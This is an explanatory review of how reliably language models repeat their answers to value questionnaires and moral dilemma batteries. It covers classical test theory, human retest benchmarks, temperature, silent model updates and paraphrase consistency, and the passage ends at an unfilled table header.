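# Test-retest reliability of value questionnaires and moral dilemma batteries given to language models

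## What the instruments are and what reliability means

A value questionnaire is a fixed list of statements or questions that people answer on a scale. Researchers use the answers to compute a score for each of several values, such as security or benevolence. A moral dilemma battery is a fixed set of short scenarios in which the respondent chooses between conflicting courses of action or rates them. Psychologists built most of these tests for people, but researchers now also give them to large language models and treat the answers as a measure of the models' values.

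Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this practice in *Large language model psychometrics*. They cautiously define a value in a model as a systematic pattern in its answers that a psychological test can detect, and make no claim about an inner state behind it. Even this definition requires some regularity. If a model rates security highly on Monday and poorly on Tuesday, with nothing changed in between, its answers show no such pattern. Psychologists call the repeatability of a measurement its reliability, and they have a well-developed theory of it.

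Each question, statement or scenario in such a test is an item. The instrument is the whole procedure used to score a respondent: the items, their wording, the answer format, the settings and the scoring rule. A researcher who rewords the instructions has therefore changed the instrument, even if the list of values stays the same.

### Five instruments and how they produce scores

The Portrait Values Questionnaire comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory arranges basic values in a circle, with compatible motives next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The revised questionnaire has 57 one-sentence portraits of a fictional person, three for each of 19 values. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar they are to each person, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after the people close to them. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues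 (2024) gave the questionnaire to six models and scored each value in the usual way, by subtracting the mean of all 57 ratings from the mean of that value's three ratings. A respondent who gives the three caring portraits 6, 5 and 6, and whose ratings average 4.2 overall, scores 5.67 − 4.2 = 1.47 for caring.

Researchers subtract each respondent's overall mean because people use the scale differently, and somebody who rates everything 5 has expressed the same priorities as somebody who rates everything 3. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) point out in *Deflecting the Value Compass* that the centred scores then sum to roughly zero, so a rise in one lowers the others. Suppose a model starts to rate the three portraits for one value two points higher and answers everything else as before. The overall mean rises by 6/57, or about 0.1, and the other eighteen values each appear to fall by that much.

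In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how much they agree with general moral statements. The statements cover five proposed foundations of morality (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity), and each foundation's score is the average of its items. A typical authority item is the statement that all children ought to learn respect for authority.

MoralChoice is a battery that Scherrer and colleagues made for language models in 2023. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes its 687 low-ambiguity and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, each with a sentence of context and two possible actions. Annotators marked which of ten common moral rules, such as the rule against killing, each action breaks. One low-ambiguity scenario offers a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run accident. In one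 high-ambiguity scenario, a relative wants help to die, and either respecting or refusing the wish breaks some rule. Shaw and colleagues measured the probability that the model assigned to answering "A" and to answering "B", rather than counting its choices. They did this with the two actions in both orders and averaged the results. A model that favours helping with probability 0.9 when that option comes first and 0.7 when it comes second scores 0.8.

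Sacrificial dilemmas are the oldest of the scenario tests. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Respondents answer yes or no, or rate the act on a scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Many researchers interpret the average over several cases as a leaning towards or against sacrificing one person to save more.

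The last type is the forced choice between outcomes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, showed people pairs of fictional patients and asked which of the two should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in the years of life they stood to gain, their dependants, their time on the waiting list and so on. A single choice of this kind says little by itself, so the scoring uses many of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that Boerstler and colleagues fitted, each feature has a weight β, and

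log-odds of choosing patient A = β₁ × (difference in feature 1) + β₂ × (difference in feature 2) + …

The fitted weights are the scores. If a year of life has a weight of 0.1 and a dependant a weight of 0.4, a patient with ten more years to gain and two fewer dependants has an advantage of 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 in log-odds, and the formula predicts that the respondent will pick that patient about 55% of the time. The weights also give the rate at which the respondent trades one attribute for another, here four years of life per dependant, without the respondent having to state it.

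### True score, error and the kinds of reliability

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the score a researcher observes. T, the true score, is the average the respondent would obtain over endlessly many repetitions of the same instrument, and E is the error on this occasion. Errors average out to zero and have no connection with the true score, so over a group of respondents the variances add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the observed variance that belongs to true differences:

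reliability = var(T) / var(X)

Researchers cannot observe T, but they can estimate reliability by giving the same people the test twice. If true scores stay the same and the errors are independent with equal variance on both occasions, the two sets of scores share only T, and the correlation between them equals var(T)/var(X), which is the reliability. For instance, if true scores on some value vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.8 scale points and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the reliability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.25), or about 0.72. Psychologists conventionally regard 0.70 as adequate, though it still leaves a good deal of noise in any one person's score.

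What counts as error depends on what the researcher repeats. Test-retest reliability compares two administrations of the same instrument at different times, so a passing mood counts as error. Parallel-forms reliability compares differently worded versions with the same meaning, so the accidents of phrasing count. Internal consistency needs only one sitting. It is the degree to which items meant to measure the same value agree with one another, and researchers usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, which for k items with an average correlation r between them is approximately

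alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire has reasonably good internal consistency when given to people. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, tested it on 53,472 people and found that it measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups. In *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, the alphas run from 0.59 for humility to 0.87 for caring about nature. With three items per value, these alphas imply average correlations between items of about 0.32 and 0.69. A low alpha need not mean a bad scale, since test makers often pick items that cover different aspects of a value, which lowers the correlations between them.

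Longer questionnaires give more reliable scores. Rahman and colleagues cut the questionnaire into three forms of 19 items, one item per value, and had 100 people complete all three. They scored only four broad groups of values. Depending on the group, reliability was between 0.66 and 0.84 for a single form and between 0.85 and 0.94 for the three forms together. This matches what the theory predicts when errors are independent. With k = 3, the formula above gives 0.85 for r = 0.66 and 0.94 for r = 0.84.

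Reliability does not establish validity, which is whether an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. A model that answers 4 to every portrait produces the same scores on every occasion, but after centring those scores are zero for all nineteen values. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks for evidence of both reliability and validity before anyone describes a model in psychological terms, and mentions models that agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. A respondent inclined to agree with any statement would do that, and would do it again on a retest. Low reliability does limit validity, however, because a score's correlation with anything else, including later behaviour, cannot exceed the square root of its reliability (assuming the errors are random). An instrument with a reliability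 of 0.66 can therefore correlate with behaviour at 0.81 at best.

### How well people repeat themselves

It would be unfair to hold models to a standard of reliability that people don't meet. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them in Britain, to rate the same six sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale twice, six to eight days apart. The correlation between the two sittings was 0.66 overall and ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 between dilemmas. An earlier study by Helzer and colleagues, with five dilemmas and a gap of at least eight days, also found a correlation of 0.66. In the 2022 study, 49% of individual ratings changed between sittings, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The ratings that crossed moved by 3.56 points on average.

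Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of these people back for a third sitting to test whether they had simply changed their minds. A considered change of mind ought to last, but those who had changed their answers between the first two sittings were more likely to change them again. People who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for only about 17% of the changes. Most of the changes therefore look like error in the sense of the equation above, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong leave open whether the test is unreliable or everyday moral judgment is this unsteady.

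Boerstler and colleagues repeated six of their kidney choices in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In their larger study, with 52 people, the average respondent made their own more frequent choice in 86–88% of presentations of the three contested pairs, and in at least 99% where almost everybody agreed on the patient. These percentages are higher than test-retest agreement, because somebody who picks the favoured patient 86% of the time gives matching answers on two randomly chosen occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Boerstler and colleagues also found that answers were less stable when the respondent's own fitted weights scored the two patients more similarly. This matters when choosing items, because lopsided choices give highly repeatable answers but reveal little about the respondent.

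Retest results for general moral statements are mixed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong quote two sets of retest correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, one from 0.68 to 0.82 across the five foundations and the other from 0.46 to 0.75. They don't give the retest intervals or sample sizes, which might explain the difference. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a student project at Duke University, compared judgments on sacrificial dilemmas with judgments on the questionnaire's items and found them about equally stable. A test-retest correlation between 0.5 and 0.8 over a week or more seems a fair summary of the human benchmark, and it comes from samples that exclude people who failed attention checks.

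Correlations also miss uniform shifts. If everyone's rating drops by one point between sittings, the correlation does not change. Ratings do fall between sessions in practice. *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices* reports that people found sacrificing one person to save others less acceptable in the second session than in the first. Someone monitoring a model for change would want to detect a uniform shift, and a high retest correlation does not rule one out.

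### What changes when the respondent is a model

People remember what they have read, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between sittings to make participants less likely to recognise the stories. This precaution is unnecessary with a language model, because separate calls share no memory unless someone puts the earlier conversation into the prompt. A researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in an afternoon without boredom or practice affecting the answers, which would be impossible with human participants.

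A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, also stay fixed between calls, so T in the equation is constant and all the variation between identical calls is error. Most of that error is sampling noise, because the software draws each word at random from the probabilities the model assigns. The user can usually reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, and if the software always takes the most likely word, the answers should repeat exactly. Perfect retest agreement then results from the setting. However, Lin warns that providers may silently update a model, changing its weights but keeping the product name, after which a retest a month later compares two different models.

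The main difference from testing people is that reliability coefficients depend on the spread of true scores between respondents, and one model is one respondent. The instrument in the earlier example has an error of 0.5 points and a reliability of 0.72 among people. If a single model answers it repeatedly with the same error, var(T) is zero and so is the reliability, though the instrument is as precise as before. With the model's randomness switched off, the error is also zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Cronbach's alpha has the same problem, since it also depends on differences between respondents.

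A reliability coefficient for a language model must get its spread from something other than differences between people. Some researchers compare many models and treat each as a person. Others correlate two runs across items, and then the result depends on the mix of items. If every scenario is obvious, the model gives nearly the same answer throughout, so even slight noise can produce a poor correlation. Adding some hard scenarios can raise the correlation without making any answer steadier. A third option is to create respondents by prompting the model to adopt different personas. Rozen and colleagues ran the questionnaire 300 times per prompt on models since superseded, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and found that repeating it with plain instructions did not produce anything like a human population. Telling the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value came much closer.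 Lin points out that a thousand answers from one model are dependent observations, so analysing them as if they came from a thousand people makes it far too easy to find significance.

Measurement error can still be interpreted without reference to a population, as the standard deviation, in scale points, of a model's score over repeats or rewordings. Researchers who want a ratio can use a generalisability coefficient, which is the share of variance in a score that would reappear with a new wording, instrument or repeat.

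The error is also the more useful figure in practice. When a model keeps changing, these tests are mainly used as a reference set, a fixed set of items asked before and after an update to detect drift. Drift here means a change in the values that the model's behaviour expresses. The observed change is the true change plus the difference between two errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, their difference has √2 times the standard deviation of one. A score with an error of 0.3 points therefore gives a before-and-after comparison an error of 0.42, which can hide a true drift of 0.2 points. Averaging 25 independent repeats on each side reduces the comparison's sampling error to about 0.085, which makes the same drift detectable.

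More repeats do not reduce errors that stay the same from call to call, such as the effect of an awkward phrase in the prompt. These errors cancel if the wording is identical on both occasions and the update has not altered the model's reaction to it. They do not cancel if someone changes the questions in between, and human data give an idea of how large the resulting error can be. In a preprint, Rahman and colleagues measured the values of 200 Americans before and after a conversation with a chatbot and found a shift of 0.31 to 0.43 points towards personal over social values, relative to a control group that read a fixed text. The three forms of their questionnaire were supposed to be interchangeable, but their average scores differed by up to 0.37 points. Rahman and colleagues could separate the shift from the differences between forms because they rotated the forms and had a control group.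 For a model, the natural control is the unchanged version, asked twice. The difference between its two sets of answers shows how much apparent drift the instrument produces when the model has not changed. This difference is the starting point for calculating the minimum detectable change, which is the smallest true change that a given design would detect with a stated probability.

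## Asking the identical question again

An unchanged model will usually answer some questions differently when given the same set a second time. The number of changed answers depends mostly on how evenly the model's probabilities are split between the options, and elementary probability gives a good estimate of it before any experiment.

### Two draws from the same model

Suppose a dilemma allows only yes and no, and the model answers yes with probability p. Answers from separate calls are independent draws. Both come out yes with probability p² and both come out no with probability (1 − p)², so

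chance that two answers agree = p² + (1 − p)²

A model that answers yes nine times out of ten has a clear leaning, but nearly one in five pairs of its answers will disagree. On a rating scale, the chance that two answers match exactly is the sum of the squared probabilities of the options. A model that splits its ratings evenly between 4 and 5 therefore gives the same rating twice only half the time, although its ratings never differ by more than a point.

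Researchers usually want to know p itself, which they estimate as the share of yes answers over n repeats. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a single draw has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n, which gives

standard error of the rate = √(p(1 − p)/n)

| p | Chance that two answers agree | Standard error, 10 repeats | Standard error, 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
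| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many calls. Ten identical answers don't show that a model is certain, because a model that answers no 26% of the time will still give ten yeses in a row about once in every twenty sets of ten calls.

Agreement percentages can also miss drift. If the probability of a yes moves from p₁ to p₂ between two occasions, the chance of agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers it from 0.82 to 0.66, which is easy to notice with enough items. A rise from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves it at 0.50, because a first answer that is equally likely to be yes or no matches any second answer half the time. Sampling repeatedly on both occasions and comparing the yes rates is a better check, because it would reveal this change.

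### Why scores look steadier than answers

Scores on questionnaires and dilemma batteries are averages over many items, so chance changes in single answers partly cancel. If a model favours the sacrifice in ten of 20 dilemmas and opposes it in the other ten, each time with probability 0.9, an average of 3.6 answers will change between two runs. The share of answers that favour sacrifice has a standard error of √(0.09/20) = 0.067 in each run, so the difference between the runs has a standard deviation of 0.095, or just under two answers. With 100 such dilemmas, an average of 18 answers would change, but the score would typically move by only 0.04. A researcher could accurately report that the model changes 18% of its answers on a retest, or that its score repeats to within a few percentage points.

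Both patterns appear in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* by Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026). They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotion and well-being, one item per request, at the providers' default temperature of 1. Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires with four-point scales, happened to appear twice with an identical prompt, which produced 139 usable pairs of answers out of a possible 150. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of those pairs, and their correlation was 0.55. A model that chose only between two neighbouring options would have to favour one of them about 82% of the time to match itself at that rate.

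Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale. Plisiecki and colleagues averaged each model's standardised answers over the 35 items, separately for each appearance, and the two averages correlated at 0.915 across the 50 models. Some of the improvement over 0.55 comes from averaging, since the mean of 35 answers has about a sixth of the random error of one answer. The rest may come from the items, most of which probably belong to two overlapping versions of a questionnaire on mental imagery and inner speech. Models differ a great deal in whether they attribute inner experience to themselves, which raises the correlation. The 0.915 therefore shows that the ordering of the models repeats, but not how precisely any one model's score repeats. Neither result concerns values in particular.

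Unusable answers complicate all such figures. In their main condition, Plisiecki and colleagues got no usable number from about 7% of requests, and they calculated agreement only from pairs with two valid answers. Under that rule, a model that refuses a question half the time and otherwise always answers 3 has perfect agreement. For a retest, it seems better to count a refusal as a separate answer.

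Averaging does not remove constant errors, which can be large. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint, had 12 models mark the same student essays several times. One or two markings per essay were enough for a model's own marks to reach a reproducibility of at least 0.80. But on 977 Brazilian essays marked from 0 to 1000, the average marks of the harshest and most lenient models differed by up to 219 points.

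### What temperature 0 does and does not fix

A language model gives every candidate word a score, and software divides the scores by the temperature T before converting them into probabilities. When only two answers are possible, this divides the log-odds between them by T. A model that answers yes with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 has log-odds of 2.2. At temperature 0.7 the log-odds become 3.1 and the probability 0.96, and at 0.5 they become 4.4 and 0.99. As T approaches 0, the probability of the likelier answer approaches 1.

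Setting the temperature to 0 makes answers repeatable but hides how strong the preference is. A model with a yes probability of 0.51 and another with 0.99 both answer yes every time. An update that moves the first from 0.51 to 0.49 flips its answer to no, though the model has hardly changed, while an update that moves the second from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves its answer the same. Repeated answers at temperature 1 are therefore more informative about drift than one answer at temperature 0. Some providers disclose the probabilities of the candidate words, which gives the probability of yes directly and removes the need to sample. This works well when the answer is the first word the model writes, but if a model reasons before answering, its probability of yes depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

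Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers either. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Computing a word's score takes a huge number of such operations on parallel processors. A busy server also batches requests that arrive at the same moment, which can change the order. The differences are tiny and matter only when the two leading words are almost tied, but once one word changes, every later word depends on it. Several hundred words of reasoning have several hundred chances for such a change, compared with one for a single-digit answer.

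Some providers also let a model decide, request by request, whether to reason. Huang (2026) reports in a preprint, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, that Claude Sonnet 4.6, run at low reasoning effort in June 2026, reasoned before answering in 59% of runs and answered directly in the rest. Repeating a prompt therefore mixed two procedures, which could favour different answers.

### Ten sorts of the same 140 statements

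*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tests repeatability at temperature 0. It uses a Q-sort, in which respondents arrange statements into columns of fixed size instead of rating each one separately. The 140 moral statements went into nine columns, from −4 (lowest priority) to +4 (highest), with 8 statements in each outer column and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people sorted the statements on a screen. Each of 12 models ranked all 140 statements, and a fixed rule divided the ranking into the same nine columns. Zheng and colleagues ran every model ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7, for 240 sorts in total. They measured repeatability as the average correlation between pairs of sorts from the same model at the same temperature.

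| Model | Repeatability, temperature 0 | Repeatability, temperature 0.7 | Similarity to human structure, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | 1.000 | undefined |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | undefined |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.982 | 0.065 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.865 | 0.237 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.751 | 0.186 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.773 | 0.371 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.478 | 0.372 |

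These correlations can be converted into the number of columns a statement moves, because every sort has the same mean and the same variance (4.57). The average squared movement of a statement between two sorts is 2 × 4.57 × (1 − r). Its square root gives a typical movement of 2.2 columns for GPT-5.1 and 1.3 for Qwen3-Max. A single sort from GPT-5.1 is therefore a poor guide to where that model places any particular statement. The average of several sorts is much more reliable. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, with runs in place of items, predicts that the average of ten GPT-5.1 sorts would correlate at about 0.90 with the average of another ten.

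Raising the temperature to 0.7 made little difference. Of the 12 models, two became less repeatable, four did not change, and six became slightly more repeatable. If random sampling were the main source of variation, nearly all of them should have become less repeatable. Some interfaces may have ignored the setting, as the almost identical figures for GPT-5.1 suggest. The task probably also adds variation, since one early difference in placing the 140 statements affects all later placements. Zheng and colleagues did not separate these causes, and with ten runs per setting, small differences between the columns are weak evidence of a real change.

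They also asked whether repeatable sorts resemble human ones. They compared the relationships among the 140 statements in the people's sorts with those in each model's, using a similarity measure that reaches 1 for a perfect match. GPT-5.1, the least repeatable model at temperature 0, had the highest similarity, and the almost perfectly repeatable Gemini-2.5-Pro had one of the lowest. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got no score.

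This doesn't show that noisy models have more human-like values, because Zheng and colleagues built each model's structure from the differences among its ten sorts. Ten identical sorts leave nothing to build from, and ten nearly identical ones leave very little, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's low score may partly reflect its repeatability. They also correlated each model's average sort with the closest of three typical viewpoints extracted from the people's sorts, a simpler check that avoids this problem. The median correlation over the 24 combinations of model and temperature was 0.143, and the highest was 0.332. The 24 include the perfectly repeatable Qwen models, so giving an identical answer every time did not make their priorities much like those of any of the three human groups.

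### The same prompts weeks later

Repeats collected within a short period can miss changes that providers make later. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, mainly to separate several kinds of answer bias, and also sent some prompts again verbatim. Claude models agreed with their earlier answers in 97.5–98.8% of cases after two to four weeks, while a GPT model agreed in only 85.6% after a matter of days. Elapsed time does not explain the difference, because the GPT model was retested sooner, and Huang treats its noisier answers as a property of that model.

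If these percentages count single yes-or-no answers and every question has the same p, the agreement formula gives a p of about 0.99 for 97.5–98.8% agreement and 0.92 for 85.6%. But 85.6% could also come from a model that is certain on 71% of the questions and evenly split on the other 29%. In that case, repeats would be wasted on the certain questions but badly needed on the split ones. Agreement close to 100% may also be a sign of saturation, where a model answers an item almost always the same way, so that neither noise nor a small change in values shows.

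In the Claude repeats, average stances changed even less than individual answers. Huang scores each model's stance from −1 (always following a moral rule) to +1 (always choosing the greater good), and no stance changed by more than 0.007. If 2.5% of a model's yes-or-no answers all flipped in the same direction, its stance would move by 0.05. If the 2.5% and 0.007 figures refer to the same answers, most of the changes must have cancelled out.

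Huang proposes these repeats as the reference level for a model that has not changed. Another comparison in the same preprint shows why such a reference is useful. Anthropic's documentation says that the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but that the surrounding software, including request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change, with minor effects. Huang compared 768 matched trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from June and August 2026, under the same model name. With reasoning switched off, the effect of option order fell by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the effect of asking about opposing instead of approving stayed at −0.273. At the low reasoning setting, the model no longer reasoned at all. Two dilemmas that it had answered in June now drew refusals.

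Huang could not identify why one effect halved. The estimate comes from 11 matched groups of trials, so the size of the drop is uncertain, though two larger comparisons found drops of 41% to 48%. Because another effect stayed the same, an overall average could easily have missed the change. Huang recommends that researchers who combine data from different dates first collect part of the old data again and report the difference.

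Sunkavalli notes that several model names are aliases, which providers can point at a new version, and that moving from one named version to the next shifted the average essay mark by up to 133 points out of 1000. To check for changes, Sunkavalli had every model mark the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at three points during data collection. The check showed that one provider had restricted an older model, which failed all 12 requests. It showed no silent change in behaviour, which is harder to detect and is the kind that matters for a retest.

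The prompt can also change without the researcher's knowledge. By default, the command-line program for Claude that Huang examined added 17,766 characters of software-engineering instructions to every question, and a later release numbered messages differently. Questions that look identical to the researcher may therefore differ when they reach the model. Researchers can avoid this by sending questions directly through the provider's programming interface and keeping a copy of exactly what they sent.

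### Comparing people's repeats with models' repeats

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave people and models the same seven personality questionnaires, which were a Big Five inventory, a Myers-Briggs type questionnaire and reworded versions of both. Sixty Chinese-speaking adults completed them twice, two weeks apart, and the correlations between the two sittings ranged from 0.716 to 0.931. Four models, all since superseded (ChatGLM3-6B, DeepSeek-V3/R1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B), completed each questionnaire 100 times. The variance of their scores over the 100 runs ranged from 0.97 to 14.62. Wang and colleagues concluded that models are far less stable than people, whose individual variance they put near zero.

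The numbers don't support that conclusion. Wang and colleagues chose variance for the models because they regard a model's personality as a distribution over runs. But a retest correlation also depends on how much people differ from one another, so a high one does not mean that each person's variance is close to zero. With σ as the standard deviation of scores between people and r as the retest correlation,

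variance of one person's score between sittings = σ² × (1 − r)

Extraversion on the Big Five inventory, which is scored from 12 to 60, had a retest correlation of 0.889 in people. Comparing the models' steadiness with people's also requires the standard deviation of people's scores. If that is 8 points, which is an assumed figure, the variance within a person is 7.1. The four models had variances of 5.1, 5.9, 5.1 and 10.6, so three of them would be steadier than a typical person. If the standard deviation is 6 points, the variance within a person is 4.0 and all four models would be less steady.

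The comparison also works in the other direction, by treating the four models as if they were four people. Wang and colleagues give each model's mean and variance, from which it is possible to estimate the correlation that two single runs would have across the models:

| Big Five scale | People, two weeks apart | Four models, estimated from means and variances |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
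| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |

By this measure, the models are less reliable than people on one scale and more reliable on the other two. Four respondents are far too few for a good estimate, and the high figures are mainly due to the two larger models describing themselves as much more agreeable and much less neurotic than the two small ones did. Wang and colleagues called models unstable on the basis of these same within-model variances.

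Human retests and repeated model runs also contain different errors. Over two weeks, people's answers can shift because of mood, ordinary events or some real change in the person, all of which lower the correlation. Wang and colleagues describe the model runs as independent runs under fixed conditions, with the same prompts and random seeds, so the variance should be mostly sampling noise. Fixing the seed before each run should normally make the runs identical. Since they varied, the seed may have been set only once for the whole series, or may have had no effect on some of the models. A fair comparison would need each person's variation in scale points, and model runs spread over the same two weeks with a record of any change the provider announced during that time.

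## Rewording the question

A model that answers one prompt the same way every time may still answer differently when someone rephrases it. A researcher who wants to know how much a model values security has no special interest in any one wording of the question, so differences in the model's answers across wordings count as error, as in any test of parallel-forms reliability.

### Making parallel forms and checking their meaning

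Researchers usually have a second language model reword the questions. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, used Llama-3-70B to write five paraphrases of every item in two tests based on Schwartz's theory: an older, 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire, and INVP, a set of 1,613 everyday scenarios in which the respondent chooses between two actions that serve different values. They also made versions with typing errors by adding, dropping, swapping or mistyping letters in one to four words.

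Other rewordings should reverse the answer. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, by Ceron, Falk and colleagues, uses 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries find a matching party. Native speakers wrote a negation of each statement by adding "not", and an opposite by changing the main verb or an adjective. For example, the negation of "The state should raise fuel tax" is "The state should not raise fuel tax", and its opposite is "The state should lower fuel tax". Someone who wants to keep the tax unchanged can reject both the statement and its opposite without contradiction, so an opposite is a weaker test of consistency than a negation.

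Longer scenarios allow smaller edits. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash remove a sentence from a story, change an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or insert an irrelevant sentence. They also had Gemini retell whole stories from a different point of view. Shaw and colleagues put an unrelated passage before the question and kept its wording the same.

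Reworded questions are parallel forms only if they keep the same meaning, and the usual checks for this are not strict. Du and colleagues first used software that scores how similar two sentences are, and the average was 0.87. This is weak evidence, since sentences that differ only in the word "not" can also score highly. Human readers are better at catching changes in meaning. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, read 657 English paraphrases that GPT-4 had written on controversial topics and removed three whose meaning had subtly changed. In one case, one version asked whether the government should provide a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, and the other asked whether this was the government's responsibility. These differ because a person can want the government to do something without thinking it has a duty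 to.

Reviewers also miss unintended changes. Two people checked 100 of the edited stories for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, and both judged that every story kept its central conflict. One noticed unintended changes in 19 stories and the other in 8. They disagreed about 25 stories, so only one story was flagged by both.

The most direct check is to have people answer both versions. Three undergraduates did this for Du and colleagues, and their choices matched on 95% of the questionnaire items and about 91% of a sample of 300 scenarios.

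### From answers to a consistency score

Suppose a model rates how similar it is to the person described in one questionnaire item, using the usual scale from 1 to 6, and does this ten times for each wording. The original sentence below comes from the questionnaire, but the paraphrases and ratings are illustrative.

| Wording | Most common rating |
|---|---|
| Original: "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to him" | 5 |
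| 1. He cares about being creative and coming up with new ideas | 5 |
| 2. It matters to him to be inventive and have ideas of his own | 5 |
| 3. He enjoys being creative and thinking of new things | 4 |
| 4. Having fresh ideas and being creative means a lot to him | 5 |
| 5. Being imaginative is one of his priorities | 4 |

Three of the five paraphrases get the same rating as the original, so the retention rate, the score Du and colleagues use for rewordings, is 60%. The six wordings form 15 pairs, and 7 of those pairs (47%) have matching ratings. If the researcher records only whether a rating is above or below the middle of the scale, all six wordings agree and the score is 100%. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same scoring rule and the same number of answer options.

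The standard deviation of the six ratings, 0.52 points, is more useful because it can be used to estimate the error in the value's score. If all three items for a value have independent wording errors of this size, their average has an error of 0.52/√3 = 0.30 points from wording alone. The third paraphrase also shows how rewording can change an item's meaning. It describes what the person enjoys, not what he finds important, so a rating of 4 might be the right answer to a slightly different question.

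Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answers instead of the answers themselves. They computed the distribution closest overall to those for the different wordings, then averaged their distances from it. The result is 0 if the probabilities never change, and about 0.46 if a model switches from supporting with certainty to opposing with certainty. Unlike the retention rate, this measure detects shifts that leave the most likely answer unchanged.

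### What the first studies found

The first studies used models that are now obsolete. Ceron and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, and drew 30 answers to every prompt. They also had six students answer 50 of the statements along with a paraphrase, a negation and an opposite of each. They measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and as low as −1 when every answer reverses. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on paraphrases and well below 0 on negations and opposites.

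| Respondent | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

For a respondent who agrees with half of the statements, a kappa of 0.90 means giving the same answer to 95% of paraphrases, and a kappa of −0.69 means reversing the answer to about 85% of negations. With a kappa of −0.36, Llama 2 would have reversed its answer to only 68% of negations. The largest Llama 2 model matched people on paraphrases but often gave the same answer to a statement and its negation, which the students sometimes did too.

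Moore and colleagues asked more than 8,000 questions, counting paraphrases and translations, on over 300 topics. Contrary to their expectations, large models were at least as consistent as people. Both were less consistent about some controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than about others. Moore and colleagues also mention 2023 personality tests of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, in which changing only the end of a question, for example by adding a double space, had large effects.

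Two of these findings have held up in work from 2025 and 2026: small models are more sensitive to wording, and instability is concentrated in contested questions. Models probably still have trouble with negation as well, since Huang's measurements of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 showed a clear difference between asking about approval and asking about opposition.

### Steady answers that depend on the wording

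Du and colleagues tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters and asked every version of every item ten times. Their flip rate is the share of items for which the same wording did not get the same answer all ten times.

| Model | Questionnaire: original | Questionnaire: paraphrases | Questionnaire: typing errors | Scenarios: original | Scenarios: paraphrases | Scenarios: typing errors |
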